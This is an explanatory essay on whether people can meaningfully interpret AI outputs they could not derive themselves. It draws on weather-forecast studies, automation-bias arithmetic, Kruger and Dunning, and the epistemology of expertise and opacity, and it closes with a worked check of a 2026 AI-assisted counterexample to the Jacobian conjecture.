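# Can humans meaningfully interpret AI results they cannot derive independently?

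## What it means to derive, check and interpret a result

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce mathematical proofs, medical predictions, chess moves and everyday advice. The people who receive these results usually did not derive them, and often could not have. A mathematician may have a correct proof that no person found, and a doctor may read a risk score whose calculation nobody in the hospital can follow. Philosophers of science and psychologists who study how people use advice ask whether such people can interpret the results or can only accept or reject them.

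The question is older than today's AI. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace the philosophical debate to Paul Humphreys, who pointed out in 2004 that many computer simulations run through more steps than a person can inspect. One strict answer, the reproduction requirement, is that a person can interpret a result only if they could have derived it. Philosophers have argued for and against this requirement, and whether it holds depends largely on what "derive" and "interpret" mean.

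Deriving a result means reaching it by one's own work. Checking a result means establishing that it is correct, whether by hand, by machine or against recorded facts. Mathematicians, for example, can use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Interpreting a result covers four separable tasks: saying what the result is, judging whether to accept it, explaining why it holds, and using it in new cases.

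### A 30% chance of rain

Most people use weather forecasts, though almost none of them could derive one. In the fall of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase means. To meteorologists, it means that when conditions are like today's, at least a minimum amount of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer there was that it will rain for 30% of the time. Someone who believes this would be sure of about seven hours of rain on a day that will probably stay dry.

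The researchers also asked at what probability of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who had picked the meteorologists' interpretation gave 55.9% on average, those who thought the forecast meant rain for a share of the time gave 53.5%, and those who thought it meant rain over a share of the region gave 50.6%. So people who misunderstood the forecast used it for a familiar decision in nearly the same way as people who understood it. The difference would show in an unfamiliar decision. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding might cancel over a 30% forecast if they thought it meant hours of rain.

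Judging whether to accept the forecast is a separate task. Anyone can tally how often rain followed a 30% forecast without knowing any meteorology, but they need to know that days are what to count for the tally to make sense. Even with a good tally, they still couldn't explain why tomorrow's figure is 30% and not 60%. The four parts are therefore separable but not wholly independent.

Being able to produce forecasts does not guarantee understanding what they mean, either. Robert Mureau of the Royal Dutch Meteorological Institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the institute sometimes asks people, including meteorologists, what a rain probability means, and finds striking confusion. Two Greek government experts described considerable disagreement among their country's meteorologists on the same question. These are interview remarks, not measurements, but they suggest that people can derive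 a result without knowing what it means.

### Three meanings of "cannot derive"

"She cannot derive it" may mean that she cannot but others can. Most patients, for example, could not work out a diagnosis from their own blood test, but a specialist could. It may also mean that no human can, or that she has lost the skill.

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps, in practice or in principle. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether the result is justified. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes from this that a system is opaque only to somebody, not in itself. Sometimes the obstacle is only legal. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate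 how likely a person is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow.

Humphreys reserves the term "essential" opacity for processes that a person could not come to know, given the kind of being he or she is. Logic does not rule out doing a supercomputer's arithmetic on paper, but a person would die long before finishing. Durán and Formanek therefore propose a common-sense reading of "could not", on which the limits are those of finite time, space and mental capacity. They also distinguish between a person who has no access to the steps of a process, perhaps because the machine discards them as it goes, and one who has every step printed out but cannot survey them all.

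Being able to follow how a result was produced is different from being able to derive it. A radiologist cannot follow the computation inside a neural network, but can often reach the same finding by looking at the X-ray. Conversely, a reader may follow every line of a proof that he or she would never have found.

"Cannot derive" means different things in different cases. AI systems make some predictions from eye photographs that no doctor can make. When a judge in a debate experiment cannot work out the answer, someone else may know it. When mathematicians had failed to prove a theorem, clearly nobody had derived it, but it is much less clear that nobody could have. A pilot who has flown on autopilot for years may have lost a skill. A radiologist reading a mammogram usually still has the skill needed, and what matters is whether the radiologist uses it once the machine has given an answer.

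### Finding an answer and checking it

Somebody who cannot derive a result may still be able to check it, because checking can be far easier than finding. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school contest that gave students five minutes to factor 8,051, that is, to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. The slow method is to try possible divisors up to the square root, which is about 90. A student who tries only primes will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Pomerance spent the first minutes looking for a clever way, started dividing too late and missed the problem. Confirming the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051.

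The multiplication settles whether to accept the answer. It does not explain how anyone would hit on it. The clever way does: 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A person who has seen this can factor 8,091, which is 90² − 3², in a few seconds. A person who has only done the multiplication must start the search again. (The trick is quick only for the small share of numbers that have a divisor near their square root, as Pomerance notes.)

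The gap between the difficulty of factoring a number and that of checking the factors widens as the numbers grow. In the 1970s *Scientific American* published an estimate that factoring one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Mathematicians factored it in 1994 using a method developed by Pomerance, and a patient person could confirm their answer with long multiplication on paper. This check works even if nobody understands the method that produced the factors or has proved that it works in general.

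*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies the point to AI advice with the example of a maze. Suppose an AI system answers that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. A person given only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses no walls confirms the answer, but one that crosses a wall doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because another route may work.

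Most advice does not come with anything like a drawn route to check. A forecast can be checked only after the decision, and one day is little evidence, since a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and no rain. A hundred such days would help, but a perfectly good forecaster could easily see anything from about 21 to 39 wet ones. In diagnosis, a clinician can look at a suspicious spot that software marks on an image, but checking the name of a disease "requires much the same reasoning as reaching a conclusion independently". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) offers this as a hypothesis about why doctors gain more from AI in detection tasks than in open-ended diagnosis. A biopsy or the course of the illness may settle the diagnosis later, but neither is a quick check when the advice is given.

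An AI's explanation does not always help a user check its answer. A common kind lists the factors that most influenced the answer, which tells the user something about the system but little about whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with explained AI advice. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In three others the pair also did better than either alone, but it did so without explanations too. Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern supports their theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but does not test it.

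### When a reviewer helps and when a reviewer harms

A person who can neither derive nor quickly check an answer must still decide whether to rely on it. Calibrated reliance means accepting automated output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow an automated recommendation or to miss a problem the system did not flag. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician abandons a correct judgment because of wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician overlooks a problem because no alert appeared.

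Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a human reviewer accepts 95% of its right answers. The accuracy of the final answers then depends on how many of the AI's wrong answers the reviewer corrects.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Reviewer corrects 60% of errors | Reviewer corrects 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (95% of 900) | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers corrected (out of 100) | 60 | 20 |
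| Right in the end | 915 (91.5%) | 875 (87.5%) |

The AI alone would get 900 right, so one reviewer does better than the AI and the other does worse. This calculation assumes that rejecting a right answer yields a wrong one, which is always true for a yes-or-no question. But a doctor who doubts a right answer may order another test and accept the answer after all, and would then do better than the table shows.

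Under that assumption, the reviewer must correct 45% of the AI's errors to break even, because that makes up for the 45 right answers the reviewer rejects. The break-even point rises as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the reviewer still rejected one right answer in twenty, the reviewer would reject about 50 right answers per 1,000, with only 10 errors to correct. Even correcting all 10 would leave the results less accurate than they were before review.

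People do fall below the break-even point in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI set to be right 75% of the time. Participants would have scored 75% by following every recommendation, but their average scores ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on how much of the AI's reasoning the screen showed. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

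Participants who saw the most information scored best, but mainly because they agreed with the AI more. Compared with participants who saw only the AI's verdict, those who also saw explanations and separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications accepted more of its right answers (77.4% against 67.8%) and caught fewer of its wrong ones (35.4% against 43.8%). The participants were ordinary buyers, as the researchers had excluded car dealers and appraisers, and they got no feedback during the study on which answers were right. Experts who got feedback might be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

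A good score is therefore weak evidence that a user has exercised any judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users who always follow an accurate system perform well but are merely complying. In the 90% example, such a user, without looking at any of the cases, scores higher than the reviewer who corrects a fifth of the errors.

The share of errors a reviewer corrects can also change over time. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Deskilling could turn the reviewer who corrects 60% of errors into the one who corrects 20%, while never-skilling would mean that a trainee never reached 60%. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports that many experts worry about both and that few data exist. A decline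 may go unnoticed while the machine is in use because, as Greengrass points out, good performance with assistance can conceal poorer performance without it.

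## The argument that interpreting requires reproducing, and the replies

The case for the reproduction requirement has two premises:

1. To interpret a result, a person must be able to tell whether it is right.
2. To tell right answers from wrong ones in a field, a person needs the skill that produces right answers there.

If both are true, interpreting a result requires the skill to produce right answers in its field. Someone who cannot diagnose illness, for example, could not interpret a diagnosis.

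This conclusion is weaker than the reproduction requirement. A professional number theorist has the skill that produces right answers in number theory, but would never have found most of the theorems in the journals. So the two premises show at most that the interpreter of a proof must be a mathematician, not that they could have found the proof. A defender of the full requirement would have to add that recognizing a hard result takes as much skill as producing it, and the factoring of 8,051 shows that this is not true in general.

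The first premise holds for only some of the tasks that make up interpretation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Anyone can say what this means, though few people can work out whether it is true. Judging whether to accept the prediction does involve telling whether it is right, but a person can do that either by redoing the astronomy or by finding out how reliable the astronomer is. The premise that this takes the astronomer's own skill is plausible only for redoing the astronomy.

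### Producing right answers and recognizing them

The best-known evidence that producing and recognizing right answers are one skill comes from psychology. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to spot an ungrammatical one. They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, they invited back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter, and asked each to grade five other students' tests. The top students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores (1 would be a perfect linear match) and were off by about 1.8 questions per test. The bottom students' grades had an average correlation of 0.37 and were off by about 3.5 questions.

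The weak students recognized some right answers, but they had also given some, averaging 9.2 out of 20 on their own tests. Recognizing and giving right answers could therefore be a single skill, or two separate skills that both depend on something else, such as how carefully a student reads.

In another experiment, which came closer to testing cause and effect, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles about cards. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5.

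Half of the students then studied a short lesson on this kind of logic, while the others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterward everyone marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of the ten correctly, and those who hadn't marked 3.5 correctly. The average score that the bottom-quarter students with the lesson estimated for themselves fell from 5.3 to 1.0.

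So teaching people to produce right answers also taught them to recognize wrong ones. But the reproduction requirement assumes the reverse, that nobody can recognize right answers without being able to produce them, and the experiment did not test that. The untrained students could have marked their work perfectly with an answer key.

Kruger and Dunning's paper is famous for a different finding, that people who do badly greatly overrate themselves. In the grammar study, students whose scores averaged the 10th percentile thought they were at the 61st. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artifact. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* points out that comparing test scores with the gap between self-estimates and test scores puts the same numbers on both sides of the comparison. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th,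 would overestimate by 53 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate by 23. The resulting chart would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though weak students had no less insight than strong ones.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated a version of this objection and answered it with the card experiment, since an artifact should not shrink after a logic lesson. In any case, the objection concerns how people rate themselves, so it does not affect the experiment most directly relevant to the premise, in which students graded other people's tests.

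The two psychologists argued that the premise holds only in fields where knowing about something amounts to being good at it, such as grammar and logic. Basketball coaches, by contrast, understand a game they may play badly, and art appraisers can judge calligraphy they could not produce. The psychologists also noted that people need a little knowledge before they can overrate themselves, which is why hardly anyone imagines they can translate Slovenian proverbs. If the same is true of judging AI answers, people who know enough to have an opinion would be more likely to overrate their judgment than people who know nothing.

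### Choosing between experts

A person who cannot examine a result can still look for evidence about its source. Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time or ability to become an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- how each expert argues and answers the other's points
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of the two, including the credentials they have awarded
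- whether either has an interest or bias
- how often each has been right before

The novice usually cannot judge the arguments directly, because they rest on claims that only experts can assess. But the novice may notice that one expert replies to every point while the other never answers. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, since a well-coached witness can look just as good. The novice then has reason to think that the expert has good reasons, without knowing what they are.

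Counting experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which tells a person how far to revise the odds of a hypothesis after new evidence. The odds should be multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When expert X endorses hypothesis H and expert Y then agrees, the multiplier is

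[P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

Suppose X endorses 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. The first bracket is 4, so a novice who starts at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, when X endorses a hypothesis. If Y is equally good and judges independently, the second bracket is also 4, and Y's agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, the second bracket is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. By the same reasoning, a user who gets the same answer from two chatbots built on one model learns little from the second.

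Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

He suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can predict the Santa Fe eclipse now, but anybody there on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees somebody get such predictions right repeatedly can infer that this person knows something, without learning any astronomy. People can come to trust weather forecasts the same way. This method isn't always available. A juror, for example, can't look into an expert witness's past record.

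Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that applying these tests properly already takes expertise. Skilled deniers of climate change argue as smoothly as climate scientists do, and sometimes have excellent credentials. The deniers attribute the scientists' agreement to groupthink, and an outsider would need detailed knowledge of the field to judge how far its members ought to rely on one another. Track records can also be hard to judge, since a driver can see that new brake pads work but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that people use Goldman's tests mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so people who start out trusting the wrong sources will extend that trust too.

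This objection is strongest for disputes that have gone on for years. Levy notes that where a track record is plain, people have usually settled the matter already. The objection is weaker where someone keeps an undisputed record of predictions and outcomes, as forecasters can. Levy also concedes that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, because the judge can build on what the rivals agree on. Researchers have tested a similar idea in experiments where non-experts judge debates between AI systems.

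### Knowledge that no one person could establish

If interpreting a result required the ability to reproduce it, scientists could not interpret much of their own work. The philosopher John Hardwig made a related point about knowledge in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His main example was a particle physics experiment reported in a paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many could not have said how a particular number in the paper was obtained. In Hardwig's view, either only the group knows the result, or individual physicists know it even though trust in their colleagues replaces part of the evidence.

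A defender of the reproduction requirement could accept that these physicists cannot interpret the parts of the experiment that others did. This is reasonable if interpreting means explaining those parts. But it would be odd to say that a physicist cannot state what the experiment found, or use the finding in the next experiment.

Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence (quoted in Duede 2022, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*). On this view, no one in the chain has to be able to establish the whole result, but for each part there must be someone who can.

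The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give another reason to doubt the requirement. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field as its experts do without being able to do its work. Collins had spent some three decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven were unsure, and the other two chose Collins.

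The test involved only one sociologist and a few questions, and nobody asked Collins to build a detector or analyze its data. Still, it suggests that someone who could not have produced a field's results can state them and discuss them convincingly with specialists. This is a problem for the claim that interpreting a result requires reproducing it.

Collins's example is less reassuring about AI. He learned to talk about gravitational waves through many years of reading and conversation with people who could do the work. If an AI system produces a result that nobody can explain, an outsider has no such community to learn from.

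### Understanding why

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, a standard that requires more than trust but less than discovery. A person who meets it can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion, and can do both in similar cases.

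The card puzzle shows the difference. A student whose reliable friend says "turn over A and 4" knows the answer, and might even memorize the friend's explanation and repeat it. If the rule changes so that a card with a consonant on one side must have an even number on the other, a student who understood the explanation will turn over B and 7, while one who had only memorized it may be stuck.

None of Hills's abilities requires having discovered the explanation. The weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's experiment could judge their own answers well after a short lesson in logic they had not worked out for themselves. The reproduction requirement is still partly right, because people who understand why a result holds can rebuild at least part of it from its reasons once somebody has shown them how. But they need not have been able to reach it unaided.

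Much then depends on whether an explanation exists that people can follow. Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in 2000, imagines a world where there often isn't one. The story's "metahumans" at least understand their own results, but they have moved so far ahead that human scientists have stopped doing original research. The human scientists instead study the metahumans' publications and take apart their inventions, and disagree about whether this is worth doing.

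### Whether a good record is enough

Modern AI systems may produce results in ways that nobody understands. Paul Humphreys wrote in 2009 that computational science pushes people away from the center of the search for knowledge. According to *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023), Humphreys compared opaque simulations to research teams in which no one person understands the whole process. But while somebody should understand each part of a paper with 99 authors, a large neural network may have parts that nobody understands.

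Durán and Formanek think that people can be justified in believing the results anyway. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a belief based on a computation is justified if the computation reliably gives true results. People can look for evidence of that reliability without following the computation's steps. Durán and Formanek name four sources: tests of the program and comparisons of its results with the world, checks on whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Such evidence helps people judge whether to accept a result but does not explain the result.

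Whether a result leads to reliable beliefs also depends on who is reading it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a rescue robot that a police officer might steer through a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen may label an object "door, 100%". A new user could easily conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt add that how reliable a belief must be depends on what is at stake. On their account, the user needs to know how far to trust the robot's labels, but doesn't need to know how to build a program that recognizes doors.

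Duede doubts that a good record is enough for deep learning, the method behind today's large neural networks. Developers train a network on some of their data and test it on the rest. But many different networks can fit the same data equally well and then behave differently in use. One reason is that unusual cases may be more common in the world than in the test data. So a high test score does not show when the network will fail, and because the network is opaque, scientists cannot simply look inside it to find out.

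Scientists also trust instruments they do not fully understand, but Duede argues that their grounds for doing so do not apply to neural networks. A Geiger counter works because radiation sets off an electrical charge inside it. Early astronomers could trust their telescopes before anyone had a good theory of lenses, because light passed through the glass the same way whether or not they understood it. No such physical process connects a network's answer with the thing it is about. A computer simulation also lacks this connection, but scientists can examine the equations and methods behind it. In deep learning, they know the arithmetic but not what general rules, if any, the network has learned.

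Duede also doesn't think that a network is like a human expert. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist cannot follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. This is good evidence because somebody can examine the proof. If a network has reasons for its answers, nobody can examine them in this way. Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he concludes that the justification must be of a new kind, which philosophers have yet to work out.

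This argument applies to answers given without support, such as a bare prediction. Duede accepts that opacity does not matter when people can verify an output independently. An AI-written proof can sometimes be verified this way, because it states its reasons even if the process that found it is opaque. Mathematicians disagree, though, about the value of a proof that a machine has checked and nobody has read.

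### Who answers for an opaque tool

Koskinen is concerned with trust as well as reliability. She starts from a view common among philosophers who study science as a group activity, that scientists have to trust their colleagues because they cannot check everything their colleagues do. A climber who relies on a rope may be disappointed if it breaks, but she has not been betrayed, because only a person can do that. Scientists expect their colleagues not only to perform well but also to be honest and careful, and can hold them responsible if they are not.

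The same goes for instruments. People who drive across a bridge are trusting its engineers. A biologist may use a microscope without understanding it, because somebody else understands it and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this chain of trust. Even the developers do not fully understand how the system reaches its results, so nobody can take full responsibility for them. Scientists may have evidence that the system is reliable, but they have no one to trust in the way they trust the maker of a microscope.

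One of her examples is a small printed image, made by Tom Brown and colleagues, that looks to people like a jumble of colors. When it appears in a photograph, programs that identify objects tend to label the photograph a toaster, whatever else is in it. The researchers had an idea of why this happens, but Koskinen says the reason is not entirely clear. The case partly supports Durán and Formanek, because testing exposed the weakness. But it also shows how a system that does well on ordinary photographs can fail in a way nobody would expect from a person.

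Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen's condition for taking responsibility is too strict. Parents do not fully understand why their three-year-old does things, but they are still responsible for the damage the child causes. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, and may come up with their reasons for a conclusion after reaching it. If taking responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for any scientific claim. Peters proposes a weaker condition, that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He warns that Koskinen's condition could give AI companies an excuse for their products' mistakes.

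He also points out that much of the AI used in science is not opaque. Simple statistical models, whose workings scientists can see, often do as well as neural networks when the data are well organized.

Peters is right that people can be responsible for things they do not understand, but being responsible for a mistake does not make them able to notice it. Parents must pay for a window their child breaks, but their agreeing to pay for any errors in the child's experiment would be no reason to accept the child's account of it. Koskinen's scientists need somebody who can tell when the system has gone wrong. Peters answers that developers and independent auditors can do this by testing, as scientific communities do with the work of individual scientists. That may well be enough for many uses, but it raises Duede's question again of how far test results can be trusted in new conditions.

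Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that AI will make real experts more valuable because people must notice its mistakes. He draws on an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared getting an answer from AI to arriving by helicopter. People who walk learn about the country on the way, including which paths lead nowhere. Tao also complained that AI tools do not accurately rate their confidence in their answers. Schliesser concludes that somebody very skilled has to check answers at the frontier of research, and that this will become harder as AI solves the easier problems and people learn less about the surrounding field. Building machines to do the checking would not end the need for experts, he argues, because those machines would also be opaque and would need checking and repair.

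This last step doesn't follow so easily in mathematics. A proof assistant can be a fairly small program that applies fixed rules, and people can inspect it even when they cannot follow the proofs it checks. Experts still have to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, and explain why the theorem is true. Schliesser's argument is stronger in fields without such programs. The argument also assumes that there will be enough experts. Many experts learned to recognize mistakes by doing work that AI is now taking over. Kruger and Dunning's card experiment suggests that people who never learn to do such work may not notice wrong answers.

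## The Jacobian conjecture: hard to find, easy to check

In July 2026, an AI system helped a mathematician find three short formulas that disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939. Nobody had found such formulas before, but checking them takes minutes, which makes the result an unusually clear example of AI output that people can verify independently.

### Reversing a polynomial map

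A polynomial is an expression that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 2x − 3x²y. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, with each entry calculated by a polynomial. For example, the map might turn (x, y) into (x + y², y). If we call the outputs u and v, then y = v and x = u − v². These formulas are also polynomials, so the map has a polynomial inverse. Squaring a number is a polynomial map too, but it has no inverse because 3 and −3 both become 9.

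The Jacobian determinant tests whether a map is reversible near a given point. To calculate it, one makes a table of how fast each output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In the example, the first output, x + y², changes at rate 1 with x and 2y with y, while the second changes at rate 0 with x and 1 with y. The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, here 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. If the determinant at a point is not zero, the map sends different points near it to different outputs, so somebody who knows roughly where the input was can recover it from the output.

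Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a Jacobian determinant that is the same non-zero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was the converse, that a constant non-zero determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. With more variables, a map might keep nearby points apart everywhere and still send distant points to the same place. A floor plan of a spiral parking ramp does this, because cars on different levels can appear at the same spot.

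Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. Two well-known mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, were among those who offered proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Others proved special cases. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, lists a proof for all maps of degree 2 or less and one for two-variable maps up to degree 100. (The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, so x²y has degree 3.)

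### The announcement

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, announced the counterexample on X on July 19, 2026. His post began "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". He thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem, and "fable" for working during that day's World Cup final. Fable was Claude Fable 5, a language model Anthropic had released in June.

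The post gave the formulas but not how Fable had found them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says in a footnote that a prompt with encouragement helped Claude disprove the conjecture. The encouragement was similar to messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which a staff member without mathematical training sent Claude in a later project. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that this was not a one-line prompt and that such a search takes real insight. The same article quotes Aaron Lou, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own.

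### Working through the check

The map takes in three numbers, x, y and z, and gives back three others:

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has no inverse if it sends two different points to the same place. The first point is x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4. Every term that contains x or y is then zero, which leaves u = −1/4, v = 0 and w = 0.

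Now take x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2. Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2. Then:

- u = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The result is again (−1/4, 0, 0), so no one can tell from this output alone which point it came from. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), needs almost no new arithmetic because it differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Changing both signs leaves u unchanged and reverses the signs of v and w, which are both 0, so the result is the same.

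It remains to confirm that the determinant is constant. With three inputs and three outputs the table has nine entries, and the determinant combines six products, each of which uses one entry from every row and every column. Three of the products count as positive and three as negative. Where x = 0, the table is simple:

| | Rate of change with x | Rate of change with y | Rate of change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
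| u | 7y³ + 3yz | 8y | 1 |
| v | 12y² + 3z | 1 | 0 |
| w | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six products contain a zero. The sixth, 1 × 1 × 2, is subtracted, so the determinant is −2 whatever y and z are.

For other values of x, one has to expand the determinant and see what cancels. Each of the three formulas contains z only to the first power, so the expansion has a part with z², a part with z and a part without z. The part with z² comes to 9x⁴(1 + xy)⁴ − 9x⁴(1 + xy)⁴ = 0. The part with z also cancels, and the rest comes to −2. By hand this takes a page or two of algebra. The Quantum Calculus post *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives three lines of code for the check.

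A person could still make a mistake in the algebra, and proof assistants guard against that. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune that the result had already passed a check in Lean when he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) uses a different proof assistant, Isabelle, to confirm all nine entries of the table, the determinant and the three points. It also proves that the conjecture fails for any number of variables above three, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case is still open.

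### Tao's digestion

As with the factors of 8,051, the check shows that the answer is right but not how anyone would find it. Mathew told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Later on the day her article appeared, Tao offered one in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Digesting a result means simplifying it, explaining it and connecting it to what people already know. Other mathematicians had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao wanted an explanation that used little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

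Tao first explains why the formulas look miraculous. A determinant built from three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. The three original polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. He concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find the example.

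He finds that the multiplication of two simple polynomials underlies it. Multiplying a linear expression as + bt by a quadratic one cs² + dst + et², where s and t are variables, gives a cubic with the coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. Multiplication is therefore a polynomial map that turns the five numbers a, b, c, d and e into four. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any one of these can serve as the linear expression, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output.

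This map also merges nearby points, because multiplying the linear expression by a number close to 1 and dividing the quadratic by the same number leaves the product unchanged. To prevent this, Tao requires that a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left-hand side, known as the resultant, is zero exactly when the two expressions share a root, so setting it to 1 ensures that they don't. If the cubic then changes slightly, its roots usually move only slightly, and one can still tell which one came from the linear expression. The map is now reversible near every point but still typically three-to-one.

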